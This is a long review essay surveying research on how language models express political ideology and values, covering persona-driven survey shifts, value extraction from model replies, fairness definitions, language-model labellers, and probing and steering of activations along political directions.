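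Similar wording can produce apparent structure even when nobody answers the questions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted 57 questionnaire items covering 19 values, such as security and hedonism, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. At first almost none of the items appeared as opposites, because embeddings also capture features of language that all the items share. Subtracting the average embedding from each one largely fixed this. The resulting similarities between values explained 55% of the variance in the similarities found in human answers.

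A researcher who finds that a model's answers to two questions correlate should therefore check whether the questions are worded alike. But similar wording may not explain all such structure. Embedding models learn from human writing, so they may place two values close together because people who write about one tend to write about the other. Questions that differ in wording but are connected in theory are more informative. For the socialist in the inheritance tax example, the tax and the closure of fee-paying schools serve the same idea of equality, though questions about them would share few words.

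*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that depends less on paraphrase. The researchers gave seven models 12 personas (left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian, each at three strengths) and asked 70 political questions. Each persona was meant to take a position on either economic or social matters, but it usually moved a model's score on both. The results clustered in two regions, one economically left-wing and socially progressive, the other economically right-wing and socially traditional. In smaller follow-up tests, the models still tended towards these regions when explicitly asked for the other two combinations of economic and social views.

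This resembles Converse's account of people who learn which positions go together. It is some of the best evidence that a model's positions are connected, although the questionnaire may exaggerate the connections if it counts some answers towards both scores. A persona called "The Revolutionary Economic Leftist" may also suggest a familiar type of person, including that person's social views. A plainer instruction, such as to favour higher taxes on wealth, would show whether the model's social positions still change along with its economic ones.

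### One ideology or many?

Personas don't have to mention politics to change a model's answers. The personas in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* mostly describe people's roles, backgrounds and interests. The study had seven open models take the Political Compass Test under 200,000 of these personas. Across personas, the positions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of the compass, and those of the largest models covered up to 49%. These figures show how far a persona can move a model's position, but not how often an ordinary persona moves it.

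Explicit political cues had more predictable effects. Right-authoritarian cues moved all seven models in the intended direction, but left-libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

A description of the user can also have a large effect. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, with and without a sentence describing the asker. Without the sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to 14% to 43% when the sentence identified the asker as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93% when it identified the asker as a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure of distance from each party's answers, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

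Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a model given a plain questionnaire assumes a left-leaning researcher is asking. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, even though the prompt did not describe the asker. Identifying the asker as an academic changed very little, which could equally mean that the models had already assumed an academic or that the description carried no political cue. The models also guessed the wanted answer just before giving their own, so the guess may have influenced their answer.

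The rightward shifts may also be larger than the leftward ones simply because a model that starts on the left has further to move to the right. Bućan and colleagues found this in their own data. On a 100-point scale, the strongest right-wing persona moved models by an average of 52 points and the strongest left-wing one by 38, but the models finished slightly closer to the left-wing extreme. Either way, a fixed set of positions can't explain why one sentence about who is asking changes a model's answers.

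*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that they adapted strongly to explicit political preferences, while race, gender, age and education had small and uneven effects. Changing a question's terms or premises affected all ten models' answers, both multiple-choice and free-text.

Bućan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and used personas that they had designed to cover the political spectrum. They report that the persona explained 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the identity of the model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. Sakhawat and colleagues found that differences between models explained over 90% of the variance, but they changed the wording and kept the persona fixed.

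The share of variance that comes from differences between models depends heavily on what else a study varies, even if the models stay the same distance apart. Suppose two models are 10 points apart, each 5 points from their average. The difference between them contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. If one persona moves both models up 30 points and another moves both down 30, the personas contribute 30² = 900, or 97% of the total. If the study instead uses two rewordings, one that moves both models up 1 point and one that moves both down 1, the rewordings contribute 1 and the models account for 96%.

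Variance shares are more useful for a single model. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of a model's compass score *C* across prompts *s* into two parts:

Var(*C*) = E<sub>*s*</sub>[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var<sub>*s*</sub>(E[*C* | *s*]).

A model's scores vary in two ways. Its answers to the same prompt are partly random, and its average score changes from one prompt to another. If the prompts are neutral rewordings, the variation between prompts measures reliability. If they include socialist and libertarian personas, it mostly measures how well the model plays those roles. A researcher who mixes both kinds of prompt can't tell whether the scores vary because the model is unreliable or because it is good at adopting personas.

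Aldahoul and colleagues also tested a more natural setting. They took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, put them to five other models and had three language models classify the replies. All five gave liberal replies more often than conservative ones, as the original GPT models had, so they leaned in the same direction as in the surveys. But models with similar net leans again behaved differently. Grok 4.1 Fast's net liberal lean was 7.1 percentage points, close to the original replies' 6.3, yet 66% of Grok's replies were neutral, compared with 81% of the originals. Grok was more conservative on war and surveillance and more liberal on criminal justice.

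Their experiment with 1,523 Americans suggests that a model's survey positions have little direct influence on its users. Participants spent three minutes discussing a policy with a model that had scored as especially conservative or liberal on it. When the model was not told to take a side, the researchers found no shift towards its survey position. They estimated an effect of −0.2 percentage points and could rule out any effect large enough to meet their threshold for a meaningful one. Instructing the model to argue its side increased the effect by 10.6 points. The null result could mean that the model hardly expressed its survey positions in ordinary conversation, or that it expressed them but persuaded nobody.

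### Respondent, population or default character?

The simplest description of a model, as a single respondent with one set of views, works reasonably well if the model's role stays fixed. Most answers stay the same when questions are reworded, the same general lean appears in many tests, and differences between models can be larger than the effects of phrasing. But the description works badly once the prompt says who is asking or whom the model should play. People also adapt to interviewers, but few would move from one party's side to the other's because of a single sentence, as models can.

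Another option is to treat a model as a population of voices, since it has learned from the writing of many people and can argue for most political positions. But a survey can estimate what share of Americans are socialists, while a model has no corresponding share, because the proportion of socialist answers it gives depends on how often someone asks for them. The voices also vary less than real people do. Simulated Republicans resemble one another too closely, and unusual combinations of views are hard to get even on request.

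The evidence best fits the view that a model has a default character and a range of positions around it. Without political cues, most tuned models give left-of-centre answers. Prompts can move them a long way, but farther and more easily in some directions than in others. Both the default and the range differ between models. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 moved an average of 24 points under the 12 personas, and Kimi K2 moved 33. Without a persona, Qwen 3.6 gave neutral answers 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6%, and their compass positions explain little of this difference.

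This description has its own difficulties. Playing a fascist doesn't change an actor's politics, and we can check by asking her offstage. We can't check a model's real views this way, because any question about them is another prompt. The default also depends on any text that a developer or app adds before the user's first message. And the description fits almost any result, since a surprising answer can always count as part of the range. To make it testable, researchers have to decide in advance which settings are ordinary and how far the answers should vary within them.

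Even then, a model may take the same position for different reasons in different settings, and its score would not show the difference. Suppose a model opposes an inheritance tax both by default and when playing a libertarian. Its default reason might be that families would have to sell their farms, while its reason as a libertarian might be that the state has no right to the money.

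## Can a model's use of political concepts be read from what it writes?

A model that opposes an inheritance tax will usually explain why if asked, and its explanation may treat freedom as a matter of property, opportunity or something else. Most software for detecting ideology discards this information. According to Daffara and colleagues, such software assigns a text to a group without showing how the text's ideas are connected. To recover this configuration, an analyst has to find the concepts, work out what each one means in context, and decide which belong together.

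### Justice in a world of triangles

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) connect Freeden's theory directly to language models. They asked seven models to imagine a world of sentient flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. Each model had to explain how to make this world just, first according to the philosopher John Rawls and then according to Robert Nozick. A web search found nothing that linked either philosopher to geometric shapes, so the models probably couldn't copy a published answer.

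The two philosophers decontest justice differently. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He allows inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefit most. Nozick starts from individual rights and considers any distribution just, however unequal, if people acquired their holdings justly and exchanged them voluntarily. A follower of Rawls would ask what the triangles' advantage does for the hexagons, while a follower of Nozick would ask whether anyone had violated the hexagons' rights.

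Asghari and Biały graded the answers much as they would grade students' essays. They looked for recall of the theory, application to the shapes, and reflection on the model's own reasoning.

| | Rawls | Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7 yes | 4 yes, 1 partly, 2 no |
| Application | 5 yes, 1 partly, 1 no | 4 yes, 3 no |
| Reflection | 1 yes, 6 no | 1 yes, 6 no |

The best answers came from QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length. On Rawls, it first proposed compensating shapes with many angles. It then noted that Rawls permits some inequalities, and suggested that a council of triangles and squares might be acceptable if its decisions improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. On Nozick, it wrote that it was "a bit stuck" because his theory concerns holdings and transactions. It concluded that the system would be just if, among other things, the shapes had acquired their angles justly.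 That condition is odd, since the shapes are created with their angles, but it keeps entitlement central to justice. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, instead credited Nozick with principles that belong to Rawls.

Some of the grades are hard to interpret. The prompt didn't ask for reflection, so the reflection grade partly measures a habit of thinking aloud. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B made the same mistake about Rawls, assuming that shapes with *fewer* angles were the disadvantaged ones, yet Llama received a "yes" for application and Qwen a "partly". Other parts of their answers may justify the difference, but Asghari and Biały used their own understanding of the theories as the standard and reported no independent grading. They also used only one prompt per philosopher. All seven models date from 2024, so their low grades are weak evidence of how today's much stronger models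 would perform.

Asghari and Biały see the best answers as partial evidence that models contain something like a map of ideological concepts. They acknowledge that the philosophers' names might simply trigger familiar sentence patterns, but they doubt that this explains QwQ's more inventive passages.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model holds either ideology. A student who supports higher taxes can still apply Nozick correctly in an exam. QwQ answered for both philosophers, so the experiment shows which configurations it can produce on request, but not which one it uses when the prompt names no philosopher. Researchers could test this by removing "according to Nozick" from the prompt and seeing whether the model checks first for a violated right or for the worst-off shape, and whether it does the same when the question is about inheritance tax.

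### From sentences to a network

Joseph and colleagues propose a way to turn large amounts of text into a network of concepts arranged in layers, with values at the bottom, then attitudes, beliefs and rationalizations. A concept can be linked to others in its own layer or a neighbouring one. For a supporter of basic income, the value of freedom from supervision might be linked to a favourable attitude towards the policy. That attitude might be linked to the belief that means tests discourage work, and that belief to the rationalization that claimants lose benefits as they earn more. Joseph and colleagues expect values to appear in text often but ambiguously, and rationalizations to appear rarely but clearly. They therefore estimate all the layers together, so that each can help interpret the others.

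They tried this on 62,045 tweets about race that 607 Twitter users sent between 2012 and 2022. The codebook listed 112 concepts from three ideologies: colour-blindness, intersectionality and white supremacy. A language model, GPT OSS 20B, labelled each tweet with the concepts it expressed, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It also labelled whether the tweet's author held the concept, rejected it or attributed it to someone else. The researchers kept the 80.4% of labels that recorded the author's own view.

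They then inferred links from co-occurrence. Two concepts co-occur if a user expresses both in the same year, even in different tweets. The expected number of co-occurrences of concepts *u* and *v* for one user is

*N* × *r<sub>u</sub>* × *r<sub>v</sub>* × exp(*w<sub>uv</sub>*),

where *N* is the number of pairings of the user's tweets within the same year, *r<sub>u</sub>* and *r<sub>v</sub>* are the rates at which the user expresses each concept, and *w<sub>uv</sub>* is the strength of association. Part of *w<sub>uv</sub>* is common to all users, and the rest comes from the user's ideology.

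Suppose someone sends 100 tweets in each of two years and expresses each concept in ten of the 200. Pairing tweets within each year gives 100² + 100² = 20,000 pairings, so with no association the expected count is 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 50. If all the expressions of both concepts fall in one year, the count doubles to 10 × 10 = 100. If the concepts fall in different years, it is zero. The count can therefore be high even if the user never connected the two ideas in a sentence, since a single news event might have prompted both. Removing the associations that all users share partly corrects for this, but not for events that only one camp discusses.

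Joseph and colleagues set out four kinds of coherence that an ideology should have. It should concern a particular area of social life, keep a core of concepts over time, belong to a group without being universal, and consist of concepts that fit together. The case study mostly assumes these instead of testing them. For example, it treats each ideology as unchanging throughout the period, and it rules out links between supporting and opposing the same policy. It does test whether an ideology's concepts are more strongly linked to one another than to outside concepts, using the ratio

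*C* = (strength of links inside the ideology) / (strength of links crossing its boundary).

The researchers compare this ratio with what randomly rearranged links would produce.

To identify the ideologies, the researchers assigned to each one, in advance, three users whom earlier research had firmly linked to it, then used the statistical model to place everyone else. The best version of the model had two ideologies, both coherent by this test, with 36% of users closest to colour-blindness and 64% to intersectionality. No version that included white supremacy had three coherent ideologies with at least some adherents each.

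The three concepts most characteristic of intersectionality were all values: collective liberation, solidarity across marginalized groups, and justice as the redress of structural inequality. Yet its values had few links to one another, with a density of 0.048 compared with 0.32 for those of colour-blindness. Its beliefs were more densely linked than those of colour-blindness, at 0.32 compared with 0.11. A concept can therefore distinguish an ideology's adherents without having many links to their other ideas, so neither measure alone can identify an ideology's core.

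The entry for justice shows how a codebook can record decontestation. The entry specifies a meaning, so a tweet that calls for justice as equal treatment regardless of race should not receive that label. But researchers have to think of the relevant meanings beforehand, as questionnaire writers do.

Rationalizations had almost no links in the resulting networks because users rarely stated them. This is a serious gap for anyone studying why people support a policy. It would be easier to fill for language models, because researchers can ask them for reasons.

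But Joseph and colleagues studied people, and their method would need some changes to work on models. The tweets came from 607 authors who chose their own subjects, whereas a model's answers follow its users' questions, so two concepts may co-occur only because people ask about them together. Researchers would have to put the same questions to every model, and probably also ask about each concept separately.

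### Values in models' own text

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted values from the replies of Anthropic's Claude models to users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation, counting as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence a reply. It found 3,307 values, most commonly helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

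This is mainly a list of values. Huang and colleagues arranged them in a hierarchy by grouping labels with similar meanings, but that doesn't show that the grouped values guide the same replies. They did find that the values Claude expressed varied with the circumstances. Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. In 20.1% of supportive exchanges, it repeated a value that the user had expressed, compared with only 1.2% of exchanges in which it strongly resisted the user.

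The list also separates personal, team, patient and learner autonomy. This partly identifies what Claude means by autonomy, because it shows who is supposed to have it. It doesn't show what they should be free from or what their freedom would consist in, two other questions that Freeden says people must settle about liberty.

In a July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic looked at which values tend to appear together. Replies that express warmth, for example, often also express encouragement and positivity. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that the study reduced the values to 339 and compared three Claude models in 20 languages. Co-occurrence does show relations between values, but the study summarizes them with four axes that, according to The Decoder, capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's values.

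Researchers can also look for values that rise and fall together across models. In an early example, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model rated how favourable its own description was. The researchers averaged the ratings for figures who shared a tag, such as support for the European Union or for free markets, and reduced the 61 tags to two dimensions. The first explained 54.7% of the variance and ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism.

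This design avoids asking models for their opinions, but the relations between tags are hard to interpret. A politician can have several tags, so if many supporters of the European Union are also environmentalists, the averages for both tags will rise together even if the model doesn't connect the two causes. A warm description of a human rights activist also doesn't show what concept of rights the model uses.

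*Generative psychometrics* measures values more directly. The method, from Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, first has a language model break a text into short statements that reveal a value, such as "Desire to perform well on the next exam". A second model, ValueLlama, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value such as achievement. If it is, its score is

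Pr(supports the value) − Pr(opposes the value),

and the author's score is the average over all the relevant statements. In a test on 200 questionnaire items, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time.

Ye and colleagues applied the method to 17 language models and correlated the scores. They compared the correlations with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places ten values in a circle. Compatible values sit side by side, and conflicting ones, such as power and benevolence, are further apart. The new method's correlations followed this pattern fairly well. Two questionnaire methods produced almost entirely positive correlations, apparently because some models rated everything highly.

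The good fit may instead come from the labeller. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values correlate and uses this to produce coherent measurements. They count this as a strength, but it makes the measured correlations poor evidence about the models under study. Suppose two values are unrelated and vary equally across models, but the labeller adds half of each model's score on the first value to its score on the second. The labeller alone will then produce a measured correlation of 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45.

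*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts value words from text written by models instead of assuming Schwartz's values. Its name comes from an old idea in psychology that the differences that matter to people end up in their vocabulary. The researchers scored 33 models on the extracted words, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards different values, for a total of 693 combinations. The scores fell into five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking and rule-following had a correlation of −0.55.

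This method produces both a list and the relations among its items, but the steering prompts make the relations harder to interpret. A model told to seek excitement will probably write less about rules, so the negative correlation between the two may mostly reflect how models play roles. The five groups also fit new data only moderately well, scoring 0.68 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.9. Schwartz's ten values fit much worse, scoring 0.23.

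The groups are very broad for political purposes. Equality, justice, rights and democracy all belong to social responsibility, while freedom of speech belongs to risk-taking. Rawls and Nozick both cared about justice and rights, so they would be hard to tell apart with this system.

Changing one of a model's values and measuring the others gives more direct evidence of how they are related. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained to express a particular value. Those trained to express justice also came to express fairness, and those trained to express honesty came to express respect and transparency. This resembles Converse's dynamic constraint, in which changing one opinion puts pressure on a person to change others. But text that expresses justice probably often mentions fairness too, so the models may have learned both directly from the training text.

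A choice between conflicting values shows which one takes priority. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) maps which values occur together in the dilemmas that people post on four Reddit advice forums. This map describes the posters' problems, not the models' values, but the study also compares how strongly three models favour each value. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Political dilemmas could reveal priorities in the same way, for example by making a model choose between equal schooling and parents' freedom to choose a school.

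### What do models mean by "fair"?

Few studies examine what disputed political words mean in models' output. The closest ones are about fairness, perhaps because economists have given it several exact definitions. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares three of these definitions. *Equitability* makes outcomes as equal as possible. *Envy-freeness* requires that nobody prefer what someone else received. The *maximin* rule, which comes from Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

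Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a violin, a bicycle and a lamp between them. Ann values them at 6, 1 and 3, and Ben at 2, 5 and 1. Ann should clearly get the violin and Ben the bicycle, which leaves the lamp to be assigned.

| | Ann's total | Ben's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the lamp | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Ben gets the lamp | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Whether Ann or Ben gets the lamp, neither envies the other. Giving it to Ben makes the outcomes equal and helps the worse-off person, while giving it to Ann produces the larger sum. Someone who gives Ann the lamp and then says "this division is fair" might mean that there is no envy, but can't mean that the outcomes are equal.

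In the study, models produced envy-free divisions more often than equitable ones and tolerated large inequalities, whereas equality of outcomes is often a better predictor of what people consider fair. Unless prompted to be fair, models tended to maximize total welfare. The results therefore concern both the meaning of fairness and its priority, since models leaned towards one idea of fairness and usually ranked efficiency above it. The meaning isn't firmly settled, though, because models given personas committed to a particular kind of fairness did not apply it consistently.

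A later comparison, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), finds that models prefer stricter fairness constraints than people do, and that their judgements are sensitive to how information is presented. The two studies may be compatible, because a model can be strict about envy and relaxed about inequality. Models may also have changed between the two studies.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) lists eleven conceptions of justice, including desert, respect for rights and freedom from domination. It asks whether learning from people in many social positions, without occupying any of them, lets models reason impartially about justice. But an impartial reasoner still needs some conception of justice, and which one a model uses is a separate question.

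Work of this kind on freedom is hard to find. Freedom has no agreed mathematical definitions to test, but a researcher could still describe several situations and ask which of them make someone unfree. These might involve a worker who must take the only job on offer, an heir who has to pay a large tax, and an adult who never learned to read.

### The labeller's own meanings

Nearly all these methods use one language model to interpret what another wrote. The interpretation matters most where the meaning of a word is disputed. For example, an interpreting model that treats freedom as the absence of interference might label the sentence "Nobody is free who must take the first job on offer" as being about equality or economic security. The resulting network would then lack a link between freedom and dependence, although the sentence states one.

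Different labelling methods can give very different results even for ordinary text. Ye, Xie and colleagues applied their method to 791 blogs and compared it with a dictionary that counts words associated with each value. The two methods' scores for the same broad values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The researchers blame the dictionary, with some justification. In one example, it counted the word "money" towards the value of power, although the blogger had found some money and handed it to the police. Still, such weak agreement does little to confirm that the new method is right.

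Labelling errors on political text can follow a pattern. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as labellers and found that tuned models avoided strong stances on a contested political task and drifted towards neutral-looking labels. Such a labeller would make any model it examined look more moderate. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) points out that people with different politics interpret the same text differently, so a labeller with a fixed lean will under-represent some of their readings. This may help explain why the three models that Aldahoul and colleagues used to classify replies agreed so little.

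The risk is greater when the labeller and the subject are closely related. Claude labelled Claude's replies in both of Anthropic's studies, and in Buyl and colleagues' study each model rated its own text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasized, and helpfulness was the most common value. They add that familiarity could make the labels more accurate. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but accepting a suggested label is easier than choosing one. A reviewer might accept "fairness" for a reply without noticing that it means equal outcomes in one conversation and reward for effort in another.

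Relabelling the same replies with a model from another developer would reveal some of these effects. If a link between two values disappears, the first labeller may have created it, but a link that survives may still reflect a meaning that both labellers learned from similar training text. Human coders with different politics are a better check. Before seeing the model's label, they could mark the passage that expresses each concept and write down what the concept means there. To limit the work, Joseph and colleagues suggest sending people the posts on which the labeller and the statistical model disagree. This is how they found the tweet by an advocate of intersectionality that the labeller had labelled colour-blind. The method would miss a mistake that the labeller made every time, because the statistical model would have learned it too.

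## What do probes of a model's activations reveal about its values?

Human or machine labellers can only work from what a model writes. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes before each word. In principle, activations could show whether a model connects an inheritance tax with ownership or with opportunity, even when its reply mentions neither. Most researchers have so far looked for something simpler, a pattern that separates left from right.

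### How researchers build a probe

At each layer, a model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with publicly downloadable weights, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a property of a text from one such list. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam ran each tweet through the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at the last token, along with the author's party.

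The simplest probe is a difference of means. If *μ<sub>R</sub>* is the average list of activations for Republican tweets and *μ<sub>D</sub>* the average for Democratic ones, the probe is

*v* = *μ<sub>R</sub>* − *μ<sub>D</sub>*.

To score a new text with activations *h*, multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and add up the results:

*s* = *v* · *h* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v<sub>k</sub>h<sub>k</sub>*.

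Researchers call *v* a direction. If we treat each list of activations as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, *v* points from the typical Democratic tweet towards the typical Republican one.

Logistic regression finds a direction in another way. It searches for the weights *w* and constant *b* that make the recorded parties most probable under the formula

Pr(Republican | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

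The two methods can give very different directions. Suppose party affects only two activations, which vary independently and follow bell curves. The first averages 4 units higher in Republican tweets, with a standard deviation of 4. The second averages only 1 unit higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means gives the first activation four times the weight of the second, and ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 77% of the time. Logistic regression divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the second activation 16 times the weight of the first and ranks the Republican tweet higher 94% of the time.

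This success rate is called the AUC, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. At layer 18, Tam's difference of means reached 0.715, and logistic regression reached 0.935 on tweets it had not been trained on. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam infers that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. That may be true, but the probe had learned from a huge set of labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without any examples. Many tweets, such as holiday greetings, also contain nothing partisan, and a forced guess about one of these counts as an error half the time.

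A high AUC shows that information about party is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. To test that, researchers steer the model, usually by adding the direction to the activations as it generates text:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv̂*,

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1 and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. If the text moves left or right with *α*, the direction can affect output. But a push may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Removing the direction is a closer test of what it normally does:

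*h*′ = *h* − (*v̂* · *h*)*v̂*.

After Tam removed this direction, the model's description of Bernie Sanders was neutral, but its text still described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care and still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Some of what the model encodes about partisanship must therefore lie outside this direction or reappear in later layers.

### A line from left to right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a finer political scale than party. They asked three open chat models to write statements as if by 552 politicians, comprising the president and everyone who sat in Congress from 2019 to 2021. They then trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, an ideal point estimated from roll-call votes. Attention heads are components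 that draw information from earlier tokens, and a model of this size has about a thousand.

Predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of 0.846 to 0.861 with the true scores of politicians outside the training set. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as the linear ones, so Kim and colleagues describe the representation as linear.

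Party alone would account for most of a correlation of 0.85, so the figure doesn't imply a fine ordering of politicians. Suppose two equally large parties don't overlap on the scale, and a probe separates them perfectly. If the rank correlation within each party is *r*, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25*r*. A probe that separated the parties but ordered their members at random would therefore score 0.75, and a score of 0.85 would require a correlation of only 0.4 within each party.

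The models might also have memorized the scores, which are on the internet. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.720 to 0.798 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the direction captures more than memorized scores for individual politicians.

Steering also affects what the models write. In 1,134 short texts on nine issues, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the text ranged from 0.381 to 0.607, depending on the model. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. GPT-4o rated the slant. Its earlier ratings of a sample had agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

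How researchers score the output matters as much as the probe. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) judged its steering partly by counting keywords, with "rights", "justice" and "equality" as progressive and "heritage" and "stability" as conservative. A libertarian essay that defended property rights as a matter of justice would count as progressive. A fall in this score may mean only that the model has changed its vocabulary.

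Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a political direction found with English texts also works in other languages. They used 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative, to find the most informative attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where the best probe was 90% accurate. While the model took the Political Compass Test, they adjusted a quarter of its heads, adding to each the difference between its mean activations on the liberal and conservative texts. The model's answers moved in the intended direction in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on English vocabulary.

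But steering also left some tests with many unusable answers. In Turkish, a liberal push raised the average number from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. In Romanian, a conservative push of the same strength raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. A compass position based on half the statements is hard to compare with one based on all of them, especially if the model stopped answering the most contentious ones.

A direction may also matter for one political task but not another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores. The directions carried over well to detecting bias in texts but less well to simulating voters, and Zhang concluded that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. Kim and colleagues warn that a single line may describe less polarized countries poorly. Nourji (2026) has begun to examine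 this by extending the approach to the European Parliament.

### When "market" lies close to "liberty"

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, replaced the single line with four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left-wing concept | Right-wing concept |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
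| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers took 970 headlines, mostly about American news, and had GPT-4o write two statements about each, one from the left-wing side of a political dimension and one from the right-wing side. They used these statements to train probes on the activations of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The logistic probes identified which side new statements came from with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model.

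The concepts overlapped. When Hu and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 3 8B at layer 20, statements in favour of the market were mixed with statements in favour of liberty. At layer 8, the directions for equality and authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite.

Hu and colleagues treat both cases as confounds, which makes sense for their purpose. Training a single left-right probe would mean giving it similar activations with opposite labels. Such a probe did lose accuracy on statements from other sources, while their separate probes stayed accurate.

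Freeden's theory suggests another interpretation. Libertarians place liberty beside property and contract, so a model that had absorbed their writings might well represent liberty and the market close together. Equality and authority could also be close together, since redistributing wealth takes a state with the power to do it. Freeden would call this proximity, but Hu and colleagues count their directions as successful when concepts from different dimensions are dissimilar. Researchers who followed this standard while studying a configuration of concepts would discard some of their best evidence.

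But closeness in activations can have more mundane causes. A plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so groups of points that overlap in it may be far apart in the full space. The statements may also share vocabulary. For example, the keywords that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o included "regulation" under both equality and authority. The similarity between those two directions had fallen to −0.17 by layer 28. This might be expected if the earlier similarity came mostly from wording, which tends to matter more in early layers.

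Researchers could separate these explanations by having other people write new statements about markets and liberty that share as few words as possible. If the concepts remain close, vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. They could also have the model read the same statements as a libertarian and then as a socialist. A configuration should bring liberty and the market closer together for the libertarian persona than for the socialist one, while similar wording would have the same effect on both. Finally, they could push the model's activations in the "market" direction and ask it whether a worker who must take the only job on offer is free. If the model becomes more likely to answer yes, and an equal push in an unrelated direction has no such effect, the market direction affects what the model takes liberty to mean.

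In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) ran tests much like the last two, but on more general concepts. They had Llama 3.1 8B play a liberal Democrat and, separately, a conservative Republican. For each role, they built 33 directions from pairs of opposite words, such as good and bad or soft and hard. They then compared the angles between the directions.

The angles changed with the persona. For the liberal persona, "collective" (as opposed to "individual") had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to 0.4 with "strong", "successful" and "good". For the conservative persona, these similarities were close to zero. Across eight language models, the changes had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between older word-association models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

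Kozlowski and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along one concept's direction while the model rated words on another concept. When two concepts were closer in the liberal role than in the conservative role, pushing along one tended to change ratings on the other more in the liberal role. Across 1,056 ordered pairs of directions, the difference in closeness and the difference in effect had a correlation of 0.69. The angles between directions apparently reflect something about how the model uses the concepts in each role.

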